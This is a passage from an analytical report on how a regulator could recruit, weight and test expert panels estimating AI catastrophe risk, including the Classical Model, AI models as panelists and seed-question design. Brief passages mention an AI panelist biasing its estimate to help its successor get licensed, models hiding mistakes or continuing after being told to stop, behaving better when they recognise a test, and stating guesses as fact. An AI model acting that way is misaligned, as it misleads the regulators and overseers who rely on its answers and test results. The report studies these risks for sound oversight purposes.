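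Five in six of the people contacted never answered, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives a fairly strong reply. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid, so concern about extinction was not the only reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few people quit over the questions about extinction.

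The best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and safety campaigners can't have produced that number. Differences in response rates could have biased the result in either direction. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People whose first degree was from Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher risk estimates, so a complete response from them would probably have raised the result.

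These checks don't rule out a subtler bias, in which researchers who find such questions silly delete the email. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested a way to gauge the effect in the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Roughly 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something as bad. If such people were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be about 18%. If they were one and a half times as likely, it would be 31%. Even the threefold difference, which is hard to believe for an invitation that didn't mention risk, would mean that nearly one researcher in five held this view.

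The direct way to check whether non-respondents hold different views is to follow up with them. Müller and Bostrom tried this for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, their survey of 2012 and 2013, after one invited speaker had replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents by personal email, and three answered. All three expected human-level AI sooner than their group's average, the opposite of what the critics would have predicted, but the other 25 still didn't respond.

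Selection effects can be much stronger when people choose to turn up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the extinction question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5% (median about 50%), compared with 16.2% (median about 5%) among the AI researchers who had answered the original question. Part of this gap comes from slightly different wording, the two years between the surveys, and the audience not being a sample of AI researchers. Still, a regulator that fills its panel with people who volunteer at a public hearing should expect a similar selection effect.

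Newer surveys of researchers are less useful for setting a probability. One by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 was about 50% larger than the 2023 survey but had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. A licensing authority can't turn that into a risk estimate, since one researcher might want a slowdown because of a 1% risk and another might oppose it at 20%.

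### The Delphi panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing thing to a large official panel, over three rounds in late 2025, and describe it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Its 272 members came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. For each risk, members divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. Of the 272, 214 finished every round.

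The members thought that AI systems with dangerous capabilities had a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took additional measures. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. For 18 of the 24 risks, the members' average estimate was at least 10%.

The team recruited panel members through four channels. It emailed people from its own database and asked participants to nominate colleagues. It tracked 826 invitations through these two channels, and 163 people (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 members (40% of the panel) presumably came through a public self-nomination form and outreach in professional networks, neither of which has a response rate. Nominations by colleagues tend to bring in people who think alike, which raises r.

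Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer may worry more than their peers. They also let members rate only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. This is sensible if the aim is informed ratings, but it selects the raters a second time, because people often specialise in a danger they take seriously. The 95% interval around the 21.5% average, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might change with other people recruited in the same way. It doesn't account for any bias common to everyone recruited that way.

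This doesn't show that 21.5% is too high. The panel knows far more about AI risk than a random sample of conference authors, and its members may be worried because they have studied it. But most of the panel works on AI risk and most conference authors don't, so a regulator deciding which group to survey would also be deciding whether most of its experts work on AI risk.

### Money

Drug regulation has produced better evidence about financial interests. Advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vote on medicines, and their members report their ties to companies. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed more than 15,000 votes by nearly 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with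 no ties. Those who served on advisory boards only for that company had about five times the odds. If members without ties voted yes half the time, these two groups would vote yes about 60% and 83% of the time. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not clearly favour either side.

Companies may hire doctors who already like their products, so the pattern doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind. Either way, their tendency to favor those products is a problem for someone choosing a committee.

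Conflicts of interest may have had little practical effect on FDA advisory committee votes. Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, and found that excluding members with conflicts would not have changed the outcome of any vote. A panel that gives probabilities has less protection, because one slanted estimate can shift the result even when one slanted vote would not change a majority. In an equally weighted linear pool of ten, a member who says 30% instead of 1% raises the average by 2.9 percentage points.

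Financial interests can bias AI experts for or against approval. Employees with shares in the applicant could lose a lot of money if the regulator refuses a licence, while a rival's employees could gain from a refusal. Researchers at a nonprofit whose donors fund it to reduce AI risk may find it awkward to report that the risk is tiny. Banning everyone with an interest would leave few people with first-hand experience of a frontier training run.

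One compromise is to have the applicant's engineers explain the run and answer the panel's questions, while people with no stake in the applicant give the probabilities. Some of the 22 experts at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) wanted developers to produce a baseline risk model for outside evaluators to challenge. They also warned against letting the same organisation sell services to a developer and later audit it.

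### Testing the remedies

The most obvious remedy is to have several bodies nominate members. If developers nominate people whose estimates are too low by 1 in log-odds, and safety groups nominate equally many whose estimates are too high by 1, the biases cancel in the average. This works only if the biases are about the same size, which nobody can check. Nominators may also start choosing extreme candidates to offset the other side's. Any error that everyone in the field makes would remain, however many bodies nominated members.

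Quotas by employer prevent the crudest imbalance, a panel drawn almost entirely from one kind of organisation. Quotas by prior view are more troublesome because they can largely fix the panel's average estimate before it meets. This would happen if, for example, a regulator reserved a third of the seats for people who have said that the risk is below 1%, a third for those who have said it is between 1% and 10%, and a third for those who have said it is above 10%. Such quotas are still valuable because they make sure that the panel hears every serious argument.

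A panel can go further by pairing people who disagree and having them work together to find out why. Saeri and colleagues think this might settle disagreements that a Delphi study can't, but the limited evidence is discouraging. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views for *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. After weeks of discussion, the concerned group still gave about a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Pairing can still help a regulator understand the disagreement, but the regulator shouldn't expect the two sides' estimates to converge.

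Disclosure takes little effort and makes other checks possible, but it doesn't remove the bias. Members had reported the ties in Pham-Kanter's data to the FDA, and their votes were still biased. Saeri and colleagues say that some of their members may have had commercial or policy interests, but that collecting answers anonymously limited the influence of these interests. Anonymity protects members from an angry employer, but it can't stop them from hoping for a particular answer. A regulator should therefore keep each anonymous answer linked to the member's type of employer and financial interests.

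With that information, an analyst can recompute the result with each group removed. In an invented example, a panel has four developer employees who each say 0.1%, four university researchers who each say 1%, and four alignment researchers who each say 20%. Every member has equal weight, and the licence threshold is again 1%.

| Members included | Average probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 7.0% | Refuse |
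| Without developer employees | 10.5% | Refuse |
| Without university researchers | 10.1% | Refuse |
| Without alignment researchers | 0.6% | Approve |

The refusal depends entirely on the alignment researchers. They may be the only members who understand the danger or the only ones who exaggerate it. The table doesn't show which, but it shows the regulator which disagreement to investigate before deciding. The rule should specify in advance what happens when removing a group reverses the decision, such as a second hearing on that group's reasons. Otherwise, officials could choose which group to leave out after seeing the answers.

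This test also misses any bias that all the groups share. The formula is a reason to look for people whose errors have different causes, such as specialists in nuclear safety, epidemiology or insurance, who know less about AI but didn't choose their careers because of a view about it. They would need a long briefing, and whoever wrote it would have a lot of influence over their answers.

A lottery deals with recruitment more directly. The regulator could publish a list of everyone who meets its definition of an expert, draw names at random, and pay well enough that most accept. It could ask those who decline for a single number and their reason, although this may yield little, since Müller and Bostrom got three replies from 28 people. Courts have the same difficulty with jurors and solve it by making service compulsory. Someone must still decide who belongs on the list, but that decision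 is public and comes before anyone knows which names will be drawn.

### AI models as panel members

All these remedies need many people who know both AI and the field at risk, and workshop participants agreed that such people are very rare. The field is so small that four of the eleven people who wrote the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues also co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of that study's authors sat on its panel. Two expert reports that seem to confirm each other may therefore rest partly on the same people.

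Superforecasters are one possible substitute for specialists. Workshop participants thought some superforecasters could match specialists on certain questions, but doubted they could do so on highly technical ones. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also found that superforecasters tend to give lower probabilities to extreme outcomes than specialists do, so replacing specialists with them would probably lower the panel's average probability for those outcomes.

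AI models are the other substitute, and they are available in any number. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave one language model five personas, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. The personas then went through Delphi rounds, with a model as the mediator.

The researchers tested accuracy on three sets of cybersecurity tasks for which other teams had already measured AI agents' success rates. They hid one result, showed the panel the rest, and asked it to estimate the missing figure. With the two leading models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the panel's estimates were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the visible results. The panel lost most of its accuracy when the researchers concealed the names of the agents and tasks, so the models were evidently using prior knowledge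 of those agents and tasks.

The models were worse at expressing uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. This matters for a regulator concerned with rare disasters, because estimating the probability of one requires getting the width of the range right.

The personas also added much less diversity than one might expect from their job titles. On a set of questions about ransomware, two personas running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after mediation. The same persona running on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after mediation. If these differences are roughly proportional to standard deviations, personas on one model have a correlation of about 0.8 before mediation and 0.99 afterwards. Five of them are equivalent to about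 1.2 independent panelists before mediation and barely more than one afterwards, and adding more personas on the same model would make little difference.

Using models from different companies helps, but they can still make the same mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz used two models to repeat a study in which human specialists had estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the specialists' median was 120 millimetres, while both models gave about 65. The specialists may be wrong, but two models that agree with each other and differ from the specialists by a factor of nearly two shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

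Human panels also disagree with each other. On one set of malware questions, two groups of human experts differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of the groups.

The clearest advantage of AI panelists is that an analyst can question them again at almost no cost. In the ransomware study, the models gave strangely low figures for ransom payments. Their written reasoning showed that most had multiplied the typical payment of $550,000 by the 30% chance that a victim pays at all, although the question was meant to cover only victims who do pay. When the researchers clarified the question and ran it again, most of the gap closed. A regulator could use models to find ambiguities like this before a human panel meets, without having to trust the models' probabilities.

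Another approach is to test several models and give more weight to the better ones. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, call their version Cooke weighting, although it doesn't use the calibration and information scores of Cooke's Classical Model. Each model answers seed questions in a subject by giving a probability for every option. Its weight for that subject is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. A model that gives the correct answer 80% twice scores 0.8. One that gives it 90% and then 1% scores 0.09, so a single confident mistake greatly reduces a model's weight.

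The benefit of weighting depended on the panel. With three strong models on a standard multiple-choice exam, the weighted panel got 94.0% right and an equally weighted one got 93.9%. With seven models of mixed quality on a harder exam, weighting raised the score from 83.8% to 87.8%, though the best single model got 88.0%. The largest gain came when the researchers added five artificial experts, including some that were reliable on other subjects but confidently wrong about economics. The equally weighted panel then got 67.4% of the economics questions right, and the weighted panel got 88.9%.

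These results show that testing can expose bad panelists when the seed questions closely resemble the target questions. Here both came from the same subject on the same exam. Zheng and Zhang warn that the weights may not carry over when the two differ. For AI catastrophes, there are no past cases from which to write closely matching seed questions.

Asking AI models how dangerous AI models are is also somewhat circular, as Jackson and colleagues point out. A capable model might recognise that its answer will affect whether a developer may train its successor, and bias the answer. Even without that intent, a model's estimates reflect its training data and its developer's later adjustments, and the developer may be the company applying for the licence. The regulator can exclude the applicant's own models, but will find it harder to exclude their influence because companies increasingly train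 models on text generated by other companies' models.

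## Weighting experts by tested calibration

A regulator can test human experts much as Zheng and Zhang tested language models, provided it has questions whose answers it knows and the experts don't. The Classical Model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues first proposed in 1988, turns the results into weights for the experts. Experts typically answer about ten of these seed questions. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) reanalyses 49 applications of the model, 21 of which used exactly ten.

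Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every seed question. Suppose the question is what percentage of a set of hacking tasks an AI model will complete in a test whose results come out next month. An expert who answers 20, 40 and 70 thinks there is a 90% chance that the result will be between 20% and 70%.

### The calibration score

The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges her own uncertainty correctly, 5% of true values will fall at or below her 5% quantile, 45% between that and her median, 45% between her median and her 95% quantile, and 5% above it. These are the expected shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

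The analyst counts how many of the N true values landed in each bin and divides by N to get the observed shares s. The test statistic measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones:

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

The sum runs over the four bins, and an empty bin adds nothing. T is zero if the shares match exactly. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are many and independent, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of bins, because the shares must add up to one). The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as T. It is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

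Take an invented Expert A whose ten true values fall into the bins as (0, 5, 4, 1). Then

T = 2 × [5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 1 ln(0.1/0.05)] = 2 × [0.527 − 0.471 + 0.693] = 1.50

and the calibration score is 0.68. Expert B's counts are (3, 2, 2, 3), so six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have caught about nine. T is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002. A simpler calculation gives the same verdict, since an expert with accurate 90% ranges would miss six or more out of ten only about once in 6,800 tests.

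### The information score and the pool

An expert could be well calibrated by giving enormous ranges, so the model also measures how concentrated the answers are. The analyst first fixes a range of possible values for each question. By default it is the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, plus 10% of its length at each end. For a percentage it can simply be 0 to 100. The model spreads each bin's probability evenly across the bin and compares the result with a uniform distribution over the whole range:

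I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

Here rₖ is the fraction of the range that bin k takes up. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answer (30, 50, 70) scores 0.55. Halving its width to (40, 50, 60) roughly doubles the score. The score also depends on how the probability is distributed within that width. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that (15, 17, 75) scores about as high as (40, 50, 60) because it puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. When answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, analysts usually calculate the score on a logarithmic scale.

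If an expert's calibration score reaches a cut-off α, their unadjusted weight is that score times their average information score over the seeds. Otherwise, it is zero. Dividing each unadjusted weight by the panel's total makes the weights add up to one. The table adds an Expert C and uses a cut-off of 0.05. The information scores are invented.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
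| Bin counts | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 6, 2, 1 |
| T | 1.50 | 15.0 | 2.98 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.002 | 0.39 |
| Average information score | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Calibration × information | 0.55 | 0.003 | 0.47 |
| Weight | 0.54 | 0 | 0.46 |

The model then averages the experts' whole distributions using these weights, a method called linear pooling. Suppose the target question is what percentage of the hacking tasks the applicant's finished model will complete, and the regulator worries about anything above 60%.

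| | 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles | Chance of more than 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10, 30, 75 | 20% |
| Expert B | 5, 10, 15 | 2% |
| Expert C | 40, 60, 80 | 50% |
| Equal weights | | 24% |
| Calibration weights | | 34% |

These global weights stay the same for every question. Item weights instead use each expert's information score on the question being answered, not their average score, so an expert who knows little about a question can give a wide range and lose influence on that question only. Here Expert A's wide answer has an information score of 0.25 and Expert C's narrower one 0.56. Expert A's weight falls to 0.44, and the pooled chance rises from 34% to 37%. Item weights work well only if experts know which questions they know least about. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, cites anecdotal evidence that item weights improve on global weights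 as experts get more training in probability.

### Where to put the cut-off

The theory behind the model requires a positive cut-off but doesn't determine its value. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) recalls that the statistician Simon French suggested choosing it by optimisation. The analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, computes the resulting pool, and scores that pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then keeps the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information.

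Optimising the weights often leaves nearly all experts with zero weight. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications and found that optimised global weights gave all the weight to a single expert in 15 of them. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, seven of the nine experts got zero weight. Cooke defends this by arguing that a zero weight usually means the remaining experts already supply the same information. Experts with zero weight also help to set the range of possible values. Hanea and Nane re-examined a study of melting ice sheets in which removing one zero-weight expert altogether cut the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

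That defence is statistically reasonable, but a licensing authority would struggle to explain that it appointed nine experts and then refused a licence on one expert's judgement. A fixed cut-off of 0.05 or 0.01 can keep more experts, but it can also exclude all of them. In Colson and Cooke's review, only 87 of the roughly 320 experts scored above 0.05, and about a fifth of the panels had no expert who did. The volcanologist Willy Aspinall usually sets the cut-off low enough to include everyone. Cooke considers this not really consistent with the theory but successful in practice.

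In the worked example, including everyone would hardly change the result, because Expert B's weight would be only about 0.3%. But raising the cut-off above 0.39 would leave only Expert A and reduce the pooled chance from 34% to 20%. The regulator therefore has to fix the method for choosing the cut-off, and decide what happens if nobody passes, before it sees any answers.

### Why calibration dominates

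Experts' information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while their calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. In the Great Lakes study, calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, so it depends mostly on calibration, and information mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

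Cooke designed the model to multiply the calibration and information scores because even someone who knows nothing can get a high information score by giving narrow ranges. Expert B is more than twice as informative as Expert A, but B's calibration score is almost 400 times lower, so B gets almost no weight. If the model added the two scores instead, B would get the largest weight on the panel.

### Rewarding honest answers

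A simpler method would choose the weights that make the pool perform best on the seeds. Cooke rejects it because those weights often have little to do with how well each expert did, and because experts might slant their answers to influence the outcome. He wants weights that form a strictly proper scoring rule, under which experts maximise their expected score only by stating their true beliefs.

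The Classical Model has this property only in the long run. If an expert narrows her ranges to look more informative, she should expect too many true values to fall outside them. With enough seeds, her calibration score will almost certainly drop below the cut-off, and she will get no weight. The proof also assumes that she regards the seeds as independent, which seeds about related quantities may not be.

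With ten seeds the incentive is weaker. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the weights encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly for each variable, and it is easy to construct a case where they don't. Suppose an expert knows all ten answers and gives very narrow ranges around them, with five true values just below her medians and five just above. Her counts are (0, 5, 5, 0), which gives a calibration score of 0.55. If she deliberately makes one answer far too high and another far too low, her counts become (1, 4, 4, 1) and her score rises to 0.83, the highest that ten seeds allow.

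A true value equal to the median counts as falling below it, which can produce an even odder result. If her medians were exactly right on all ten questions, her counts would be (0, 10, 0, 0) and her score 0.001, lower than Expert B's. Analysts would notice a case this extreme, but milder ones are possible. Hanea and Nane give an example in which four exactly correct medians reduce an expert's score from 0.83 to 0.39.

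### The argument over p-values

In the Classical Model, an expert's calibration score is a p-value. The weights depend on the numerical values of the scores and not just on their order, as Calleo (2026) notes in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. The model therefore comes close to treating a p-value of 0.68 as nearly twice as good as one of 0.39, whereas statisticians normally use a p-value to decide whether the evidence against a hypothesis is strong enough to reject it.

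Luck can shift a lot of weight between good experts. If two people are both perfectly calibrated and answer many seed questions, each one's score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About half the time, one will score at least twice as high as the other. Hanea and Nane, who favour the model, say that all scores above a threshold such as 0.05 should count as good and that small differences between them mean little. That is a sensible way to read the scores, but the standard formula still gives more weight to higher scores above the threshold.

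The p-value also combines how badly calibrated an expert is with how much evidence there is. If Expert A answered 100 seeds and the true values fell into the bins in the same proportions as before, T would be ten times larger and the calibration score would fall from 0.68 to 0.002, the score Expert B got for missing six out of ten. A's errors would be no larger, but they would be much harder to attribute to chance, so analysts adjust for the number of seeds before comparing scores from different studies. Within one panel everyone normally answers the same seeds, which makes the problem less serious, but adding seeds still tends to shift weight towards fewer people.

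Ten seeds cause a different problem, because a perfectly calibrated expert would have an average of only 0.5 true values in each outer bin, and the chi-square approximation is poor with so few. Cooke accepts that ten seeds can reveal only gross differences between experts, but replies that panels usually contain such differences. He adds that the model uses the p-value to measure how well the data support an expert's probabilities, not to reject experts.

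This reply works for a panel like the Great Lakes one, where luck could not plausibly explain the gap between the best and worst scores. It works less well if everyone scores badly. An expert with a score of 1 in 10,000 would get about ten times the weight of an equally informative colleague with 1 in 100,000, although neither has shown any skill at judging uncertainty. Hanea and Nane think equal weights are much better in that situation, and a licensing rule could switch to equal weights automatically if no expert reached a stated minimum score.

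Analysts can also correct an expert's judgments instead of discarding them. Expert B's ranges are consistently too narrow, so an analyst might widen them while keeping whatever B knows about the middle of the distribution. Hartley and French's *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts* describes a model that uses the seed questions to recalibrate judgments in this way and also allows for experts whose answers are correlated.

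### A catastrophe is not a quantity

The Classical Model, as analysts normally use it, requires target questions with numerical answers, such as a percentage, a cost or a rise in sea level. A licensing authority wants to know whether a training run will cause a catastrophe, which is a yes-or-no question. An expert can answer it with a probability, such as 1%, but not with the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles the method normally uses.

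An expert might still say "1%, but it could be anything from 0.1% to 5%". Hanea, McBride and colleagues explain in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* why this range isn't a substitute for quantiles. A one-off event has no true probability that anyone could later check against the range. Such bounds may help experts think and show how unsure they feel, but nobody can score them the way the Classical Model scores quantiles.

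The easiest solution is to test experts on quantities and then use their global weights to average their probabilities of catastrophe. If Expert A (weight 0.54) says 0.1% and Expert C (weight 0.46) says 3%, the weighted average is 1.4%.

This assumes that people who are good at giving quantiles are also good at judging the probability of a single event. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill transfers between types of task, and recommend asking seed and target questions in exactly the same format. They cite two studies in which experts who gave better quantiles tended to give worse estimates of how strongly quantities depend on each other. The seeds also test the wrong part of the scale, because the approval threshold may be 1 in 10,000 and ten questions can barely show whether an expert understands a 1-in-20 chance.

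**Scoring event probabilities.** The regulator could instead use yes-or-no seeds, such as whether a certain kind of security breach will happen before June. Cooke's method has a version for this. Experts sort events into ten probability bins, with midpoints of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. For each bin, the analyst compares the share of events that happened, sᵢ, with the midpoint pᵢ:

Iᵢ = sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − sᵢ) ln[(1 − sᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ)]

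If bin i contains nᵢ events, the statistic is Σ 2nᵢIᵢ. The calibration score is again a p-value, here from a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom.

Testing calibration this way requires too many questions. A rule of thumb in Hanea and Nane (2019), *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, requires both nᵢpᵢ and nᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to be at least 4, where nᵢ is the number of events an expert places in a bin and pᵢ is the bin's probability. The 5% bin alone then needs 80 events, and all ten bins need at least 288, even if each expert spreads the events ideally. A 1% bin would need 400 events, and a 1 in 10,000 bin would need 40,000. Unsurprisingly, Hanea and Nane could find only a couple of real applications.

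Hanea and Nane propose a score that needs fewer questions because its exact distribution is known. It compares the total number of events that happened with the total the expert's probabilities imply, but errors in opposite directions can cancel. One participant in a forecasting tournament answered ten questions, and the only event that participant had put in the 5% bin happened. The new score was still 0.86, while Cooke's was 0.20. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that their score is erratic near the top of its scale and needs more work.

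Forecasting tournaments usually score each probability separately instead of grouping forecasts into bins. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Cooke objects that scores of this type can rank a badly calibrated forecaster above a well calibrated one. In his example, two people each forecast rain on 1,000 days, using ten probabilities (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%) on 100 days each. The first is perfectly calibrated, with rain on 5 of the 5% days, 15 of the 15% days and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second gets the better quadratic score, 0.835 against 0.665 on a scale where higher is better, though Cooke warns against basing decisions on that person's forecasts.

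In this example, the second forecaster is better for a decision that depends on a threshold. Suppose a couple hire a tent whenever the chance of rain exceeds 15%. They would hire one on 800 of the 1,000 days with either forecaster. With the first, they would get wet on 20 days and pay for 320 tents they didn't need, compared with no wet days and 300 unneeded tents with the second. The second forecaster does better at every threshold that separates the forecasts, because rainy days always get higher probabilities than dry ones. A regulator that approves or refuses licences has good reason to value both calibration and this ability to distinguish between cases.

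The Brier score is less useful for very rare events. If the event doesn't happen, forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 get scores that differ by only about a millionth, even though the approval threshold might lie between the two forecasts.

Hanea, McBride and colleagues consider it legitimate to ask for a distribution when a probability can be read as a relative frequency. For instance, the panel could estimate how many serious incidents of a stated kind happen per year among companies running models like the applicant's. The Classical Model applies because this rate is a quantity. If the rate is λ per year and incidents occur independently, the probability of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). The analyst averages this probability over the expert's whole distribution for λ.

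Suppose an expert's quantiles for the yearly rate are 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, and the range of possible values runs from 0.00001 to 0.1. If probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each bin, the chance of an incident within a year is 0.38%. That is almost four times what the median rate alone would give, and half of it comes from the top bin, the 5% of the distribution above 0.01. Extending the range to 1 would raise the chance to 1.05% without any change in the expert's quantiles. With an approval threshold of 1%, that would turn an approval into a refusal.

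The default rule, rather than the expert, sets the upper limit using the highest quantile that anyone on the panel gives, so even a panel member with zero weight could change the decision. Cooke chose an information score that isn't sensitive to the tails because expert judgment constrains them poorly. That is sensible for most applications, but the probability of a rare disaster can depend almost entirely on the tail. A regulator that asks for rates should also ask for a 99% or 99.9% quantile, or at least fix the upper limit in advance and publish how much the answer changes with that limit.

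Rates also suit some parts of the problem better than others. Break-ins, model thefts and escapes from test environments can happen many times, so experts can estimate how often they occur, and those estimates can be checked against later events. But the chance that an escape leads to a million deaths is another one-off probability, and someone still has to estimate it. A panel could use calibration weights for the rates and report that last estimate separately, showing each member's answer, so that weights based on measurable quantities don't make an untested estimate look accurate.

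## Finding seed questions for AI risk

A regulator that wants to weight its panel by calibration needs ten or more seed questions about AI, drawn from the same field as the target question. The experts must not know the answers, and the analyst has to learn them soon enough to compute the weights before the decision. Seed questions should also require the same kind of reasoning as the target question. For example, a couple who want to know how well the bride's mother predicts attendance could test her on other family weddings. Correctly estimating the cost of the flowers wouldn't make her attendance forecast any more believable.

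For AI catastrophe, these requirements conflict. The events most like it have never happened, and most questions that can be answered soon are about test scores.

A seed question also needs an answer that doesn't depend on the panel's own opinions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts (LEAP), whom the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. One survey question about AI progress was to be settled by a later vote of the panel itself. As the blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, this meant respondents were predicting their colleagues' votes. Someone who expected rapid progress but thought the others would be slow to admit it should have given a low answer. The institute corrected its description of the question but defended wanting questions it could score.

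### Five candidates

| Candidate seed | Who may already know the answer | Likely wait | Likeness to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of an unreleased model on a public test | Many of the developer's staff | Weeks | Low |
| Time horizon that an outside evaluator will measure | Some staff, from internal tests | Weeks or months | Moderate |
| Result of a withheld alignment test | Nobody, if the evaluator runs it after the panel answers | Days or weeks | High |
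| Rate of misbehaviour in an audit of real use | Staff who read the logs | Months | High |
| Number of serious incidents reported in the next six months | Nobody | Six months or more | Fairly high |

Test scores make convenient seed questions because they are numbers with a known release date and leave little to argue about. But an expert can predict them well without being able to judge whether people would lose control of the model.

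A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR publishes time horizons for software tasks. These are somewhat more directly related to the danger, since a model that can work alone for days has more opportunity to do damage before anyone notices. However, they still measure a model's abilities rather than how it will behave.

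Withheld alignment tests are the best of the five. An evaluator outside the company writes scenarios, keeps them secret, and asks the panel to predict the percentage of runs in which the model will, for example, hide a mistake or continue after being told to stop. The evaluator runs the test only after sealing the panel's answers, so nobody can leak the result. To answer, experts have to think about what a system does when its task and its instructions conflict, which is also central to judging loss of control. A model may recognise the test and behave better than it would elsewhere. The result would then be a poor guide to the model's safety, but the question would still be a fair seed because it asked only about the test.

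Seed questions can also come from audits of real use. Before Anthropic reviewed its sample of Claude Mythos 5 uses, for example, a regulator could have asked a panel how often the model would state an unverified guess as fact (the answer was 4.6%). However, the company draws the sample and decides what counts as an unverified guess, and its staff may have a good idea of the rate from working with the model.

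Incident counts suit a panel that also has to estimate yearly rates, but they depend on reporting habits as well as danger. A new reporting law could double the count even if the danger stayed the same. Financial losses also reflect more than AI risk. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022, but the total includes a lot of fraud unrelated to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. At most one of these forecasts can be scored, and neither can be if progress falls between slow and rapid.

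Small details of wording can decide whether an event counts. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

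A regulator should write more seed questions than it needs. Open Philanthropy, a funder, commissioned a set of forecasts on AI progress in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Some of the others had horizons of more than six years and weren't due yet, but at that resolution rate, a regulator that needs 20 answers should start with about 32 questions.

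### Leaks and stale questions

Abaluck would test his AI evaluators on events such as release dates and security incidents short of disaster. Inside information about such events is an advantage for the evaluators, but it spoils the result of a test of human calibration.

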